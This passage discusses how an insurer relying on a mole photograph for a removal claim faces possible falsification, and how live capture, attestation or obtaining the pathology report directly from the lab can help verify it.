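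If an insurer uses the same photograph to decide whether to pay for the mole's removal, the patient or the clinic may gain from a false result. This makes live capture and attestation easier to justify, although the wider photograph may still not show whose body it is. A dermatologist can examine the mole in person before an operation. An insurer deciding on a claim afterwards can't arrange that examination, but it can request the pathology report directly from the laboratory that examined the tissue.
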